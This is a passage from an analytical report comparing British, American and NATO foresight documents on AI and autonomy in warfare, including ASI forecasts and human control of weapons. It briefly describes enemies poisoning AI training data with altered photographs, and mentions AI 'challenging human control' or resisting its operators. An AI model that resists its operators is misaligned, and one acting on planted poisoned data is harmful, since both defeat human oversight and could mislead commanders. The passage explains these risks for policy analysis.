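The ministry did not say whether planners should prepare for ASI or accept the risk. Two of its other predictions make that choice more important. It thought states and others were unlikely to respect international law and agree norms for new technology, so it did not expect rules to limit how anyone used ASI. The ministry also called it a good bet that technological superiority would be hard to maintain. That is plausible for drones, which rivals can buy or copy, but it may be wrong for ASI, because the first country to have it could use it to improve its technology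 faster than anyone else.

### From approving each shot to starting the process

In 2018 the ministry wrote that policy, not technology, would decide whether a human was needed in the decision loop. FOEs 2040 made the technology's performance the main condition for reducing the human role further. According to the paper, if AI "verifiably outperforms humans", the shift from a human in the loop to a human on the loop will continue to "human-starting-the-loop", and in some circumstances perhaps to a human out of the loop.

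The ministry did not define the new term. It presumably means that a person sets a task, such as protecting a harbour until dawn, and the machine makes the decisions that follow. This is not new for a single weapon, since somebody has to switch on any autonomous weapon. The term is more meaningful for larger decisions, such as ordering AI to defend a whole coastline for a month. Having a person set the task also means that someone identifiable gave the order, which matters if a court later has to decide who was responsible for a death.

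"Verifiably" is a demanding condition because nobody can fight a war hundreds of times to find out whether software or generals run it better. Engineers can make that kind of comparison for a missile-defence system by testing it and human crews against hundreds of targets. For a whole war, armed forces would have to rely on simulations, and software that wins in a simulation may be exploiting a flaw in it. A government that was losing a war might use the software without proof that it was better than its generals.

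The ministry also expected more of AI in command than it had before. It thought forces in 2040 would be widely scattered, and that units might rely on "AI-enabled mission command" to operate partly or fully independently when communications failed. In mission command, a senior officer states the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to choose how to achieve it. In 2015 the ministry had avoided calling weapons "autonomous" because none could understand a commander's intent. By 2026 it was using the word freely and expected AI to help with mission command, which depends on understanding that intent.

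One of the ministry's good bets is that people and AI working together will outperform either alone. This is reasonable while each is better at something, but it fits less well with the possibility of artificial superintelligence (ASI). A strong chess player working with a computer could once beat a computer playing alone, but the best programs are now so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. If the same happened in military planning, the bet would fail, and the case for keeping people involved would have to rest on law and accountability rather than on better results.

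### AI against AI

The UK Ministry of Defence also discussed trust in AI, warning that enemies could sabotage AI systems or poison their data, which means planting misleading examples in the data a system learns from. For instance, an army might leak thousands of photographs altered to make its missile launchers look like fuel lorries. If the other side trained its software on them, the software might ignore real launchers during an attack.

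The ministry expected armed forces to respond by using AI to detect, counter or deceive the enemy's AI. This contest could make crises more dangerous even if no system failed. Commanders who suspected tampering might ignore a true warning, or react too early because they no longer trusted their software to warn them in time. The ministry also expected that it would be hard to tell whether a person, a machine or a team of both had made a decision. If a warship fires across another's bow, the second captain needs to know whether the shot was a deliberate signal from a government or a software error, because the right response to one could be a disastrous response to the other.

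The ministry similarly argued that drone swarms, autonomous weapons and AI that advises commanders could together "overmatch human control" of escalation before a war begins. It added that the routine presence of uncrewed machines could itself increase the risk of miscalculation. But uncrewed machines can also make restraint easier. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

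A newer idea in FOEs 2040 is that civilian software could cause a military crisis. The ministry wrote that "civilian AI agents", commercial satellites and automated supply systems might produce effects that look the same as preparations for an attack. Suppose a storm closes a major port, and AI agents working for shipping companies book every spare lorry and cargo aircraft in the region within minutes. A neighbouring country's warning system could misclassify this as mobilisation. Keeping a human in the loop for every weapon would not remove this danger, because the false alarm would begin outside the armed forces.

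### Why old equipment keeps its value

In the same report that calls ASI feasible, the ministry expected "rapid and radical" technological change to coexist with older and less sophisticated systems in 2040. If an enemy cut off access to satellites or computer networks, forces might return to obsolete equipment, which could prove unexpectedly resilient. A wired field telephone, for example, still works when radios are jammed. The ministry also thought that large numbers of cheap weapons could defeat a few very advanced ones.

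The war in Ukraine supports much of this argument, since both sides have used decades-old artillery alongside modern drones. But the argument is strongest for technology that depends on a network. In 2024 the ministry had described "edge" AI, which runs on the device itself and needs little or no connection, although its examples were smart clothing, contact lenses and phone apps. A drone with such software can keep looking for targets after jamming cuts its link to the operator. As more AI runs this way, cutting the enemy's communications will do less to restore the value of older weapons.

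The ministry summed up the operating environments of 2040 as both revolutionary and evolutionary. It is hard to think of an outcome that would prove this wrong. An army could cite it to justify either buying thousands of autonomous drones or keeping its tanks.

### British wording before and after 2022

The comparison below pairs two reports on future operations, from 2015 and 2026, with two broader GST editions, from 2018 and 2024.

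| Subject | FOE 35 (2015) | GST 6 (2018) | GST 7 (2024) | FOEs 2040 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of weapons | Western forces likely to insist that people choose targets | Policy will decide, not technology | Governments will take different positions | Control loosens if AI verifiably outperforms people |
| AI in command | Computers might suggest courses of action | AI will probably make decisions automatically | AI improves command and decision-making | AI becomes a core part of decision-making |
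| Most advanced AI mentioned | None | "Autonomous intelligence", which many researchers expected by 2050 | Self-coding AI, in the longer term | ASI, feasible by 2040 but improbable |
| Obstacles to adoption | Mainly law and ethics | Culture, policy and commercial developments | Cost, law, ethics and slow procurement | Distrust, policy and regulation |

The ministry made bold claims about AI in war in 2018, cautious ones in 2024 and bold ones again in 2026. But it never returned to its 2018 view that AI might alter the nature of war. FOEs 2040 said only that technology was poised to redefine the "character" of warfare.

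AI also remained one subject among many. FOEs 2040 uses the same six drivers as GST 7, and its paragraph on the technology driver does not mention AI by name. If ASI arrived by 2040, it could affect the economy, the balance of power and the speed of every other technology in the report. But the ministry gave ASI only one paragraph and one line in a list, and did not adjust its forecasts for missiles, submarines and sensors to account for it.

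The ministry also continued to emphasise adoption. Even in its bet on ASI, it focused on who would adopt the technology, which treats ASI as equipment that a government can choose to buy or refuse. A caption in FOEs 2040 refers to ASI "challenging human control", but the dangers in the text come from enemies who tamper with AI, people who distrust it and machines that act too fast. The ministry did not discuss an AI system that resists its own operators. In 2018, when it expected much less of the technology, it had at least mentioned that some people feared this.

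## Why has no US edition appeared since 2021, and what fills the gap?

No edition of *Global Trends* has appeared since 2021 because Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, cancelled the next one in August 2025 and abolished the team that had drafted it. The draft remains unpublished. Other US documents since 2022 discuss AI in war, but none replaces *Global Trends*. The Air Force described four futures for 2040 in March 2023, the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment mainly covers the year ahead, and a congressional committee covered AI in a review of the reforms that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001.

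### The end of the Strategic Futures Group

Gabbard abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote *Global Trends*, under "ODNI 2.0", a plan to shrink the Office of the Director of National Intelligence by nearly half and save at least $700 million a year. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the plan accused the group of having "neglected to fulfill the purpose it was created for" and of letting a "deep state" use it for partisan ends. Gabbard's staff had reviewed the draft 2025 edition and concluded that it broke professional standards of analysis to promote a political agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

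ODNI's directive on analysis lists nine standards of tradecraft, such as describing the quality of sources and explaining uncertainty. The office did not say which standards the draft broke, or quote any of the text. The directive also requires analysts to be independent of political considerations, so a draft that campaigned for a policy would have breached it. But a finding can conflict with a president's priorities without advocating a policy. An analyst who expects melting ice to open Arctic routes to Russian warships has to report that, regardless of the president's views on fossil fuels. Without seeing the draft, outsiders cannot tell whether it advocated a policy or reported unwelcome findings.

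The edition was also five months overdue when Gabbard stopped it, as new editions normally came out by the March after a presidential election. The council had done much of the work under President Biden, and President Trump's appointees then had to decide whether to publish it. The council had likewise done most of the research for the 2021 edition during Trump's first term, then published it two months after Biden took office.

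Other parts of the plan also favoured short-term work. Gabbard told the agencies' advanced research body to address near-term problems instead of investing in "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant". She also closed the External Research Council, which had advised on intelligence analysis and whose members ODNI described as politically appointed partisans. A study of the 2040s would have been vulnerable in this reorganisation even if nobody had objected to its politics.

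### What critics said, and what is known of the draft

Paul Pillar, a former intelligence officer who served on the National Intelligence Council, called the accusations nonsensical in The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*. He argued that hardly any other intelligence product is so detached from current policy disputes, because the reports look fifteen to twenty years ahead and identify possible problems without proposing solutions. He also credited earlier editions with recognising that global pandemics and increased migration were possible.

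Pillar's argument is persuasive about the series as a whole but weaker as a defence of the 2025 draft, because his evidence comes from earlier editions. Looking decades ahead does not always keep a report out of politics, since a projection of the climate in 2045 bears on what a government does about oil and gas now.

Unnamed former officials thought the draft's treatment of climate change was the real difficulty. They told the New York Times that it had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to SAN's *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. They did agree with Gabbard that the draft conflicted with the new president's policies. Jake Sullivan, defending work done while he was Biden's national security adviser, denied that *Global Trends* had ever pursued a political agenda and said the country might be less prepared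 for threats such as climate change without it.

None of these public accounts describes what the draft said about AI. There is no evidence that AI had anything to do with the cancellation, or that the team had changed its mind about how soon AI would matter in war. The draft may not have taken a bolder view than the 2021 edition, even though it was written after the release of ChatGPT. Britain's GST 7 came out almost two years after ChatGPT, yet it relied mostly on older sources about AI and was more restrained about AI in combat than the 2018 edition.

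### Has anyone restored the report?

Congress requires some intelligence reports by law, including ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which is required by Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2021. No law seems to have required *Global Trends*, which helps explain how a director could end the series with an announcement. The National Intelligence Council presented it as its own project and cited no statute requiring it.

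By early December 2026 there was no public sign that Congress or the intelligence office had brought it back. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the committee sent to the full Senate in May, has a section on a "China-Taiwan Strategic Warning Task Force". Warning of one possible war is useful but much narrower than studying the world of the 2040s. Another section would repeal certain requirements for reports and briefings.

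Gabbard has since left office. Trump made Bill Pulte acting director and nominated Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, for the permanent post in June 2026. At his Senate hearing in July, Clayton promised timely, objective and independent intelligence, according to Frudd's *Takeaways from DNI nominee’s confirmation hearing* (2026). He also wanted the agencies to focus more on AI, other emerging technologies and China's economic challenge, according to IANS's *Trump Intelligence nominee puts China's economic challenge, AI in focus* (2026). That interest in AI could lead to a new long-range study, or equally to more reports on what Chinese laboratories are doing this year.

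In October, the White House also put Clayton in charge of its AI policy. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that he would lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. This would complicate any revival of *Global Trends*, because much of the series' value came from its distance from policy. A new edition would have to judge the long-term effects of AI while the head of the intelligence agencies was also responsible for the government's approach to it.

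Rebuilding would also take time. The 2021 edition took three years, and at that pace a team that started in January 2027 would finish in early 2030, nine years after the last report. The team would have to finish in two years to have a report ready for the president who takes office in January 2029.

### Four Air Force futures for 2040

Military planners have continued to look ahead. The Joint Staff's *Joint Operating Environment 2035* dates from 2016, and the Army's 2024 outlook stops at 2034. The *Air Force Global Futures Report* (2023) is closer to *Global Trends* in method and covers a 17-year horizon.

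The Air Force's planners collected early signs of change from public sources, then held six workshops and online groups on military functions such as protection, command and supply. They looked for extreme ways each trend might develop. Using a method adapted from the University of Hawaii, they sorted the results into four types of future, in which trends continue, run into limits, leap to a new level or break down. The method requires at least one future in which technology advances far faster than people expect, which is an advantage over *Global Trends 2040*, whose scenarios did not vary the pace of technology.

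| Future | What AI and autonomous systems do | Human control of weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Continued Growth | Narrow AI sorts sensor data and proposes plans; autonomous aircraft accompany crewed ones | A treaty requires a human in or on the loop |
| Transformational | AI running on quantum computers compares thousands of possible outcomes in seconds | Machines select some targets themselves |
| Constrained | Autonomous sensors help guard bases, but intelligence work returns to human analysts | The United States restricts automated defences; its rivals do not |
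| Collapse | AI spreads to small states, criminals and terrorists, who use it mainly to deceive | Little discussed |

In the Air Force's Continued Growth scenario, self-driving cars, drones and delivery robots are common in every major city, but public fear has led to strict limits on military autonomy. In the early 2030s the United States signs a United Nations treaty that requires a human in or on the loop for tactical and operational decisions to use physical force. Worries about "runaway automation" also keep the armed forces from fully using AI in command. The Air Force does not say whether China and Russia sign the treaty, but it expects rivals to flout other security agreements in this scenario.

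The treaty might restrain less than it appears to. In the same future, sensors and narrow AI let long-range weapons threaten thousands of targets at once. If software proposed 1,000 targets in an hour to one operator, the operator would have 3.6 seconds for each. That would satisfy a rule requiring a human on the loop, but few people would call it careful judgement.

The Transformational future goes furthest in removing people. Factories in orbit make munitions, and autonomous systems choose targets and hit them within seconds. But the phrase "taking humans out of the loop" refers mostly to chores such as scheduling flights and maintenance. In cyber operations, events move too fast for commanders to change much once they have chosen a plan, so war games, legal review and estimates of civilian harm have to come first. The UK Ministry of Defence arrived at a similar idea in 2026, which it called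 "human-starting-the-loop".

The U.S. Air Force attributes much of this speed to quantum computing, which is a doubtful explanation. Quantum computers are expected to be much better at particular kinds of problem, such as breaking some codes and simulating molecules, but nobody has shown that they would make machines generally better at planning a battle. Ordinary computers could already run thousands of simple simulations in seconds in 2023, and it is harder to build a simulation that resembles the war.

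The planners reserved this future for revolutionary technology. Its main breakthroughs are gene editing, which is used in genetic weapons, and space weapons that can strike instantly from orbit. AI plays a supporting part. The planners defined general AI as a system that could solve many problems in any field, noted that it "does not currently exist" and did not use it in any of the four futures.

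In the Constrained future, the technology exists but American institutions cannot make full use of it. Politicians hold back automated defences because of the risk to civilians. Law and policy also prevent intelligence agencies from using tools that companies and rival states already have. Analysts return to older methods, which people trust more but are slower and open to human bias. The planners listed AI among the trends with the greatest effect on each military function in the other three futures, but did not list it for any function in this one.

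Collapse describes a future in which AI, autonomy and quantum computing spread so widely that weak states and individuals gain more from them than the countries that developed them, contrary to the usual assumption that advanced technology favours the powerful. Networks of automated accounts impersonate real people and evade detection software. False data contaminates so many sensors that intelligence officers have to disconnect from their networks and rely on eyewitnesses. Automated maintenance fails as supply chains break down, and the Air Force goes back to doing the work by hand.

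In an appendix, the planners rated the likely impact of AI as high and that of autonomous systems as medium, the same as immersive virtual worlds, or "metaverses". Each rating combines how soon a trend might matter, how plausible it is and how severe its effects would be, so a medium rating could mean either severe effects far in the future or modest effects soon.

The report came out less than four months after ChatGPT and does not mention chatbots or language models, so it is poor evidence of how American planners responded to them. It also states that its views are the authors' own and not the official position of the Air Force or the Defense Department.

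### The agencies' one-year view

The 2026 threat assessment is more recent and more authoritative. It presents the collective judgement of the intelligence agencies, based on information available up to 14 March 2026. It focuses on the most serious threats "primarily during the next year" and covers long-term dangers mainly where early action might prevent them.

The technology chapter has a section on AI. The agencies say that armed forces in recent conflicts have already used AI to guide targeting and speed up decisions, which they regard as a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare. They also expect AI to help design weapons, affect attack and defence in cyberspace, and give uncrewed vehicles more autonomy. They want engineers to reduce the risks of autonomous systems before armed forces deploy them widely, and insist that people must keep control of them. The section does not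 mention AGI.

Elsewhere in the assessment, the agencies say that the fundamental principles of warfare have not changed. British military writers, who hold that the nature of war never changes, would find this hard to reconcile with a shift in that nature. The agencies were probably using "nature" more loosely, to mean how armies fight. Their evidence from Ukraine fits that reading, since they say drones and autonomous weapons have made each side adapt its tactics faster, within weeks.

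The agencies do look further ahead on some subjects, projecting that the number of missiles threatening the United States will rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They offer no comparable projection for AI, mentioning only China's aim of overtaking the United States by 2030 and effects that will grow in "the coming years". They could have estimated, for instance, how many countries will have weapons by 2035 that choose their own targets, although missiles are easier to count and analysts can watch the factories and test sites.

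According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), US intelligence agencies increasingly treat AI as a strategic matter and not just a technical one. The article also notes that they left out disinformation, a danger that *Global Trends* had linked with AI in 2021.

### Congress and the failure of imagination

The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) came out on 31 August, shortly before the 25th anniversary of the attacks. It is mainly about how well the intelligence reforms of the 2000s have worked. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* estimates that about a tenth of its roughly 56 pages concern AI.

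The committee took its main argument about AI from Ben Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who had advised the Biden White House on the subject. Buchanan told the committee that AI presents a challenge similar to the one officials faced before the 2001 attacks. The commission that investigated those attacks blamed them partly on a "failure of imagination", because officials did not take seriously a threat that fitted none of their categories. Buchanan said AI is advancing faster than government institutions are adapting, and the most important evidence about it is in private companies.

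International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026) presented this as a warning that AI could lead to a disaster on the scale of 2001. Buchanan's comparison was about how institutions miss a new danger, and he did not predict an attack of that size. The committee goes on to describe mostly current dangers, such as more sophisticated cyber attacks and cheap propaganda. In a separate passage on drones, it warns that large swarms could overwhelm existing air defences.

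His point about private companies is important for foresight because an official who wants to know how capable AI will be in five years needs to talk to the laboratories building it. The published acknowledgements of *Global Trends 2040* included no laboratories that specialised in AI. Reviving the series with the same contacts would not solve this problem.

The House Intelligence Committee also cited the 2004 commission's advice to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination", and called for better analysis of long-term strategic risks. A year earlier, the Director of National Intelligence had ended one such routine, a public report every four years.

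### Comparing American views before and after 2022

These documents differ too much to stand in for a new edition of *Global Trends*.

| Document | Published | Looks ahead | Whose view it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Trends 2040* | March 2021 | 19 years | The National Intelligence Council's |
| *Air Force Global Futures Report* | March 2023 | 17 years | The authors' own |
| Annual Threat Assessment | March 2026 | Mainly one year | The intelligence agencies' collective view |
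| House review | August 2026 | No fixed period | A congressional committee's |

*Global Trends 2040* has two sentences on "AI enhanced warfare", while the 2026 assessment has a full section on AI. American officials may have become much more concerned between the two, but the difference in coverage doesn't show that they did. The assessment is about immediate threats, and AI was a more immediate matter in 2026 than in 2021, whatever anyone believed about 2040. The agencies also had to agree on the assessment's contents, which tends to remove speculation, while the National Intelligence Council could speculate freely in *Global Trends*.

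Comparing annual assessments with each other is fairer, since each covers roughly the same period for the same readers. These comparisons can show when the agencies began to treat AI as urgent, but not whether they now expect autonomous weapons or AGI to arrive sooner. The latest published view on that question in the main American series dates from March 2021, twenty months before the release of ChatGPT.

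## Did NATO's technology reports shift in the same way?

NATO's technology reports shifted in only some of the same ways. They gave AI a more prominent place after 2022, and they stopped calling artificial general intelligence (AGI) unlikely. But their dates for the most advanced military AI moved later between 2020 and 2023, and in 2025 NATO published no separate date for AI. None of the reports' chapters on AI goes as far as the UK Ministry of Defence's FOEs 2040, which called superintelligence feasible by 2040.

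### How NATO makes the reports

The NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO) runs joint defence research for the allies. Its trend reports look 20 years ahead and focus on technologies, such as quantum sensors and hypersonic missiles. Scientists and defence analysts write them, so they should be better placed than general foresight teams to judge what AI can do.

*Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040* (Reding and Eaton, 2020) draws on workshops, national research programmes, published studies of the future and "technology watch cards". STO's researchers use these cards to describe a new technology, how mature it is and what it might do for armed forces.

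*Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043* (Reding, Martín Blanco and colleagues, 2023) added a survey of STO's network of about 5,000 researchers. About 8%, or some 400 people, replied. They estimated how mature each technology was and when it would be fully mature, but only for subjects they knew, so probably fewer rated AI.

The 2023 team also counted scientific publications, using a program that drew on more than 7 million documents and 200 million abstracts. The counts show which subjects researchers are working on, and where. The program covered only sources in English, and the team called its results "more indicative than definitive". Counting papers also misses research that companies don't publish, a serious gap in a field that companies lead.

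The next report, the NATO Science & Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, was released on 9 April 2025. It again drew on surveys and workshops, and staff used AI tools to help analyse national strategies and think-tank papers. But it organises the results around six broad trends, one of which is a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology. A chart plots each trend by impact and date of maturity, so AI and quantum technology share one position. A second volume, with recommendations on technology for future warfare, is classified, so NATO may have more precise judgements that it has not published.

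### What the ratings measure

In 2020 and 2023 STO rated each technology's maturity by "technology readiness level", a scale from one to nine that NASA developed. At level 1 someone has observed the basic principles. At level 4 components work in a laboratory, at level 6 a prototype works in realistic conditions, and at level 9 the finished system has worked in real missions. STO then estimated the year each technology would be fully mature.

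That date is partly a claim about adoption, because software cannot reach level 9 until an armed force has used it on a mission, however capable it is. The scale also suits missiles better than AI, because a language model might be at level 9 for translating documents and level 3 for planning a campaign. STO divided AI into three or four areas to deal with this, but each area was still very broad, and Reding and colleagues admitted that such assessments would be "somewhat fuzzy".

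STO rated impact by how much a technology improves performance, such as speed, range or accuracy. It called an improvement of 10–50% "moderate", one of 50–100% "high", and anything above that "revolutionary". It also rated a technology revolutionary if it lets forces do something that was previously impractical. If an analyst who checks 100 satellite images an hour could check 130 with AI, the impact would be moderate. If the analyst could check 250, it would be revolutionary.

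Software that replaced the analyst's whole headquarters would also be rated revolutionary. Two of the three areas of AI already had that top rating in 2020, so STO could not have used the scale to show that it later expected much more of them.

### Which AI ratings moved

| Area of AI | 2020 rating | 2023 rating |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced methods | Revolutionary impact; level 4; mature by 2030 | Revolutionary impact; level 3–4; mature in 2035 or later |
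| Applications | Revolutionary impact; level 6; mature by 2030 | High impact; level 5–6; mature by 2025–2030 |
| Close teamwork between people and machines | High impact; level 4; mature by 2035 | Revolutionary impact; level 3–4; mature in 2035 or later |
| Countering enemy AI | No separate rating | Revolutionary impact; level 3–4; mature by 2030–2035 |

STO pushed back its date for advanced methods by at least five years. Applications might arrive slightly sooner than it had thought in 2020, but with less effect. STO raised the expected impact of teamwork between people and machines, but did not rate any area as more ready than before.

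These changes are weaker evidence of growing caution than they look. STO based its 2020 readiness levels mainly on its own technology watch and added the survey in 2023, so the group of raters changed. The label also changed, from "advanced algorithms" to "advanced AI", and the 2023 report describes the newest work in that area as moving towards general AI. Respondents with that more ambitious goal in mind would tend to give a later date.

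The timing of the survey matters even more, because the answers behind the report's AI ratings predate the release of ChatGPT, the event that is supposed to divide "before" from "after". The survey ran from early September to early November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, and NATO published the report in March 2023. The team was following generative AI by the time it finished, since it illustrated the report with Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator released in December 2022.

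STO's main judgement hardly changed. In 2020 Reding and Eaton wrote that AI and four other technologies were already disrupting military capabilities or would do so significantly within five to ten years. Lindley-French (2023), in *NATO Technology Trends 2023-2043*, quotes almost the same sentence from the 2023 report. The ten-year limit had moved from 2030 to 2033 only because three years had passed. Because the sentence also covers disruption that has already begun, it would be hard to prove wrong in either year.

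Reding and colleagues also warned that AI's weaknesses could lead to another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, in five to ten years. AI systems were brittle, easy to deceive and hard to understand, which made commanders either distrust them or trust them too much. They cited the 2020 report for the warning, so it was at least partly repeated from earlier work.

NATO clearly changed its rating of one technology, data. In 2020 STO listed data as a disruptive technology in its own right and expected parts of it, including advanced analytics, to be mature by 2025. According to Wilton Park's *Science and technology trends* (2025), NATO had taken data off the list by April 2025 because it regarded the technology as mature, but had kept AI on it.

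### Generative AI and AGI

| | 2020–2040 report | 2023–2043 report | 2025–2045 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Machines doing tasks that normally require human intelligence | Systems that analyse their surroundings and act, with some autonomy, towards specific goals | No formal definition |
| Main military uses | Decision support, combat simulation, cyber defence, sensors, autonomous vehicles | The same, plus logistics, medicine, disinformation and countering enemy AI | Planning, tactical decisions, intelligence, cyber defence, command |
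| Full maturity | 2030–2035 | 2025–2030 for applications; 2035 or later for advanced AI | No separate date for AI |
| Generative AI | Absent from the main entry on AI | Mostly synthetic images, fake media and propaganda | Will transform research |
| AGI | Unlikely within 20 years and perhaps impossible | A direction for research, with no date | "Even more revolutionary" if anyone develops it |

The 2020 statement on AGI is unusually clear for a foresight report. Reding and Eaton called human-level AI a "significant (and potentially impossible) technical challenge", noted that 60 years of research had not produced it, and judged it unlikely within 20 years. They gave no percentage, but readers can check this forecast in 2040. The British ministry has published no comparable judgement.

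In 2023 STO did not repeat that judgement in its chapter on AI, but it included cards describing imagined developments, meant to start discussions. One describes a "virtual command advisor" that reasons like a person and advises commanders during operations. Another describes a general AI that surpasses humanity. The cards don't include dates or probabilities.

By 2025 the NATO Science & Technology Organization had shifted to treating AGI as a possibility, but only in a single sentence that begins with "if". Nobody outside the organization can tell from that sentence whether its estimate of the probability rose from, say, 5% to 10% or from 5% to 60%.

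The sentence comes from a passage on research, in which STO says that generative AI will transform how scientists work and make discoveries. NATO went further here than the British ministry, which had not made this link when it discussed self-coding AI in GST 7. If AI speeds up research, quantum computers and new materials may also arrive sooner. Yet in the same chapter STO repeats an expert estimate of 2029 for reliable quantum computing without asking whether AI might change it.

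Much of the rest of the chapter is about rivalry between the United States and China. STO compares their research spending, doctoral graduates and most-cited papers, much as the British ministry did in GST 7. These figures help to show which country is ahead, but they are of little use for predicting what AI will be able to do in 2035.

STO says less about war itself. It expects AI to improve command and give forces a more complete picture of the battlefield. It says allied armed forces require a human in the loop because the technology is still imperfect, and warns that relying too heavily on AI could affect escalation. *A Critical View Of NATO’s Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* faults the report for treating technology as an outside force that shapes politics. This criticism seems overstated, since STO also argues that competition between the powers will drive research.

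### A second NATO view and a European one

Allied Command Transformation, the NATO headquarters that plans how allied forces should change, has its own foresight series. Its *Strategic Foresight Analysis 2023* (2024) looks ahead to 2043 and is closer in scope to GST. The team worked on it from October 2022 to November 2023, so most of the research came after ChatGPT's release. About 800 people took part in workshops and other meetings for the report.

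The command concluded that AI and other new technologies would reshape states, societies and armed forces "with unprecedented speed", which is stronger language about pace than the British ministry used in GST 7 a few months later. It also expected these technologies to make strategic surprise and unintended escalation more likely. But the command chose to focus on risks and the most demanding outcomes, so its wording may reflect that choice as much as any new belief about AI. It considered climate change the most consequential of its seven drivers, and it gave no separate date for its main finding on AI.

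The command built its scenarios from two variables, the level of disruption and the degree of international cooperation. Technology is one cause of disruption, alongside climate change and scarce resources. Like the British scenarios, these therefore do not treat the pace of AI as a separate variable.

The European Defence Agency, which helps European Union governments plan their military capabilities, expected new technology and robots to dominate beyond 2040, according to Shephard Media's *European Defence Agency report predicts multi-domain operations, new tech and robots* (2023). The agency was using its study to help set priorities for defence ministers to consider in November 2023.

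In 2020 STO expected autonomous systems to be mature by 2025, at least 15 years before the "beyond 2040" date for their dominance. The two dates are compatible, since a technology can work long before it dominates, but together they imply that adoption takes 15 years or more. That is plausible for warships but too long for drones in wartime, as Ukraine has shown. "Beyond 2040" also has no end date, so a delay would not easily prove the prediction wrong. We can't tell from a single European report from 2023 whether the agency changed its mind after ChatGPT.

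### Why agreement among the teams is weak evidence

All these teams expect AI to change war considerably over about 20 years. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had reached that conclusion separately. Suppose a team is twice as likely to predict that AI will transform command by 2040 if that is true as if it is false. One such prediction doubles the odds that it is true, and four independent ones multiply the odds by 16 (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). If three of the teams took the idea from the fourth, all four predictions together only double the odds.

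The real teams fall somewhere between these cases, and there are many links among them:

- STO drew on Allied Command Transformation for its reports, and the command describes its own findings as "in synergy" with STO's.
- STO's 2025 report thanks the British defence ministry's science laboratory and the European Commission's research centre. In FOEs 2040, the British ministry thanks NATO's foresight staff.
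- The 2023 STO team used the European Defence Agency's lists of technologies, the British ministry's science strategy and reports by RAND, whose European arm has also worked for the British ministry.
- Wilton Park (2023), a conference centre that belongs to the British Foreign Office, reported on a conference on future war specifically designed to complement STO's 2023 report.

On its website, NATO Allied Command Transformation describes AI as "a prime advantage" to nations that incorporate it into their military systems. The US National Intelligence Council made much the same prediction in 2021. The command may have reached its view independently, but the two statements are similar enough that they should not count as separate evidence.

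Successive editions are also not independent. STO based its 2023 impact ratings largely on the results of its 2020 report, so an unchanged rating may mean only that nobody had a strong reason to change it.

NATO Allied Command Transformation observed that the allies' ideas about the future "do not align by default" and set out to give them a shared baseline. The 32 allies expect to fight together, so they have good reason to plan on similar assumptions. But if an assumption about AI is wrong, they may all share the mistake, and they will not find it by reading one another's reports.

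Disagreements between the reports are more informative than agreements, because copying cannot explain them. After 2022, both the British and NATO reports began to describe AI as a central prize in the rivalry between the powers. They disagree about how far AI might advance. On the public evidence, only the British ministry claims that superintelligence is feasible by 2040. However, FOEs 2040 came out 11 months after STO's latest report, and a NATO report written in 2026 might have made the same claim.

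## How accurate have the reports been about AI and war?

Most of the firm, dated statements about AI and drones in these reports have held up so far, and a few came true a decade or more before the date given. But the reports contain few statements firm enough to check. Their largest failure so far is that no edition of either series before 2022 anticipated the general-purpose language models that military staffs now use.

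### Is it fair to score them?

*Global Trends 2040*, published by the National Intelligence Council in 2021, says in its foreword that its goal is "not to offer a specific prediction" of the world in 2040. It nevertheless forecast that the number of devices connected to the internet of things would grow from 10 billion in 2018 to 64 billion by 2025. Industry counts for 2025 were roughly 20 billion, about a third of that. Different definitions of a device may explain some of the gap, but it is hard to call the forecast a success.

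Jon Western, a political scientist, raised a better objection in Duck of Minerva's *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), which is that a government that acts on a forecast may change the future and so make the forecast look wrong. For example, a navy might read that drone swarms will overwhelm its ships by 2035 and buy better guns. If the ships survive, the forecast was a useful warning even though its prediction was wrong. This objection matters much less for claims about technology worldwide than for warnings about a government's own forces, because no foresight report from London or Washington determined how many drones Ukraine would build.

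Western also feared that more precise forecasts would make officials overestimate their accuracy. That could happen, but vague wording is a problem too, because readers interpret the same words as different probabilities.

*Foresight Myths, Debunked* (2025), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, rejects the charge that futurology is "tea leaf reading", provided that people do it professionally. Comparing old reports with events is one of the few ways to check whether foresight practitioners met that condition, so they have a reason to want it done.

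### Which statements can anyone test?

A date and a firm verb make a statement testable, at least in principle.

| Wording | Example | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Will", with a date | Armed remote and automated systems "will proliferate" by 2035 | Yes, after defining "proliferate" |
| "Likely", with a date | AI will surpass people on image-based tasks by 2030 | Yes, after choosing the tasks |
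| "Possible", with a date | Fully autonomous weapons choose their own targets by 2040 | It can come true but cannot fail |
| "May", with a distant date | Language software "may be helping" to break down language barriers by 2055 | No |
| "Could", with no date | AI and robotics "could be as transformational to warfare as radio and aviation" | No |

The National Intelligence Council called autonomous weapons "possible," so its forecast for 2040 cannot be proved wrong. It is consistent with the weapons being common by then and with nobody having built one.

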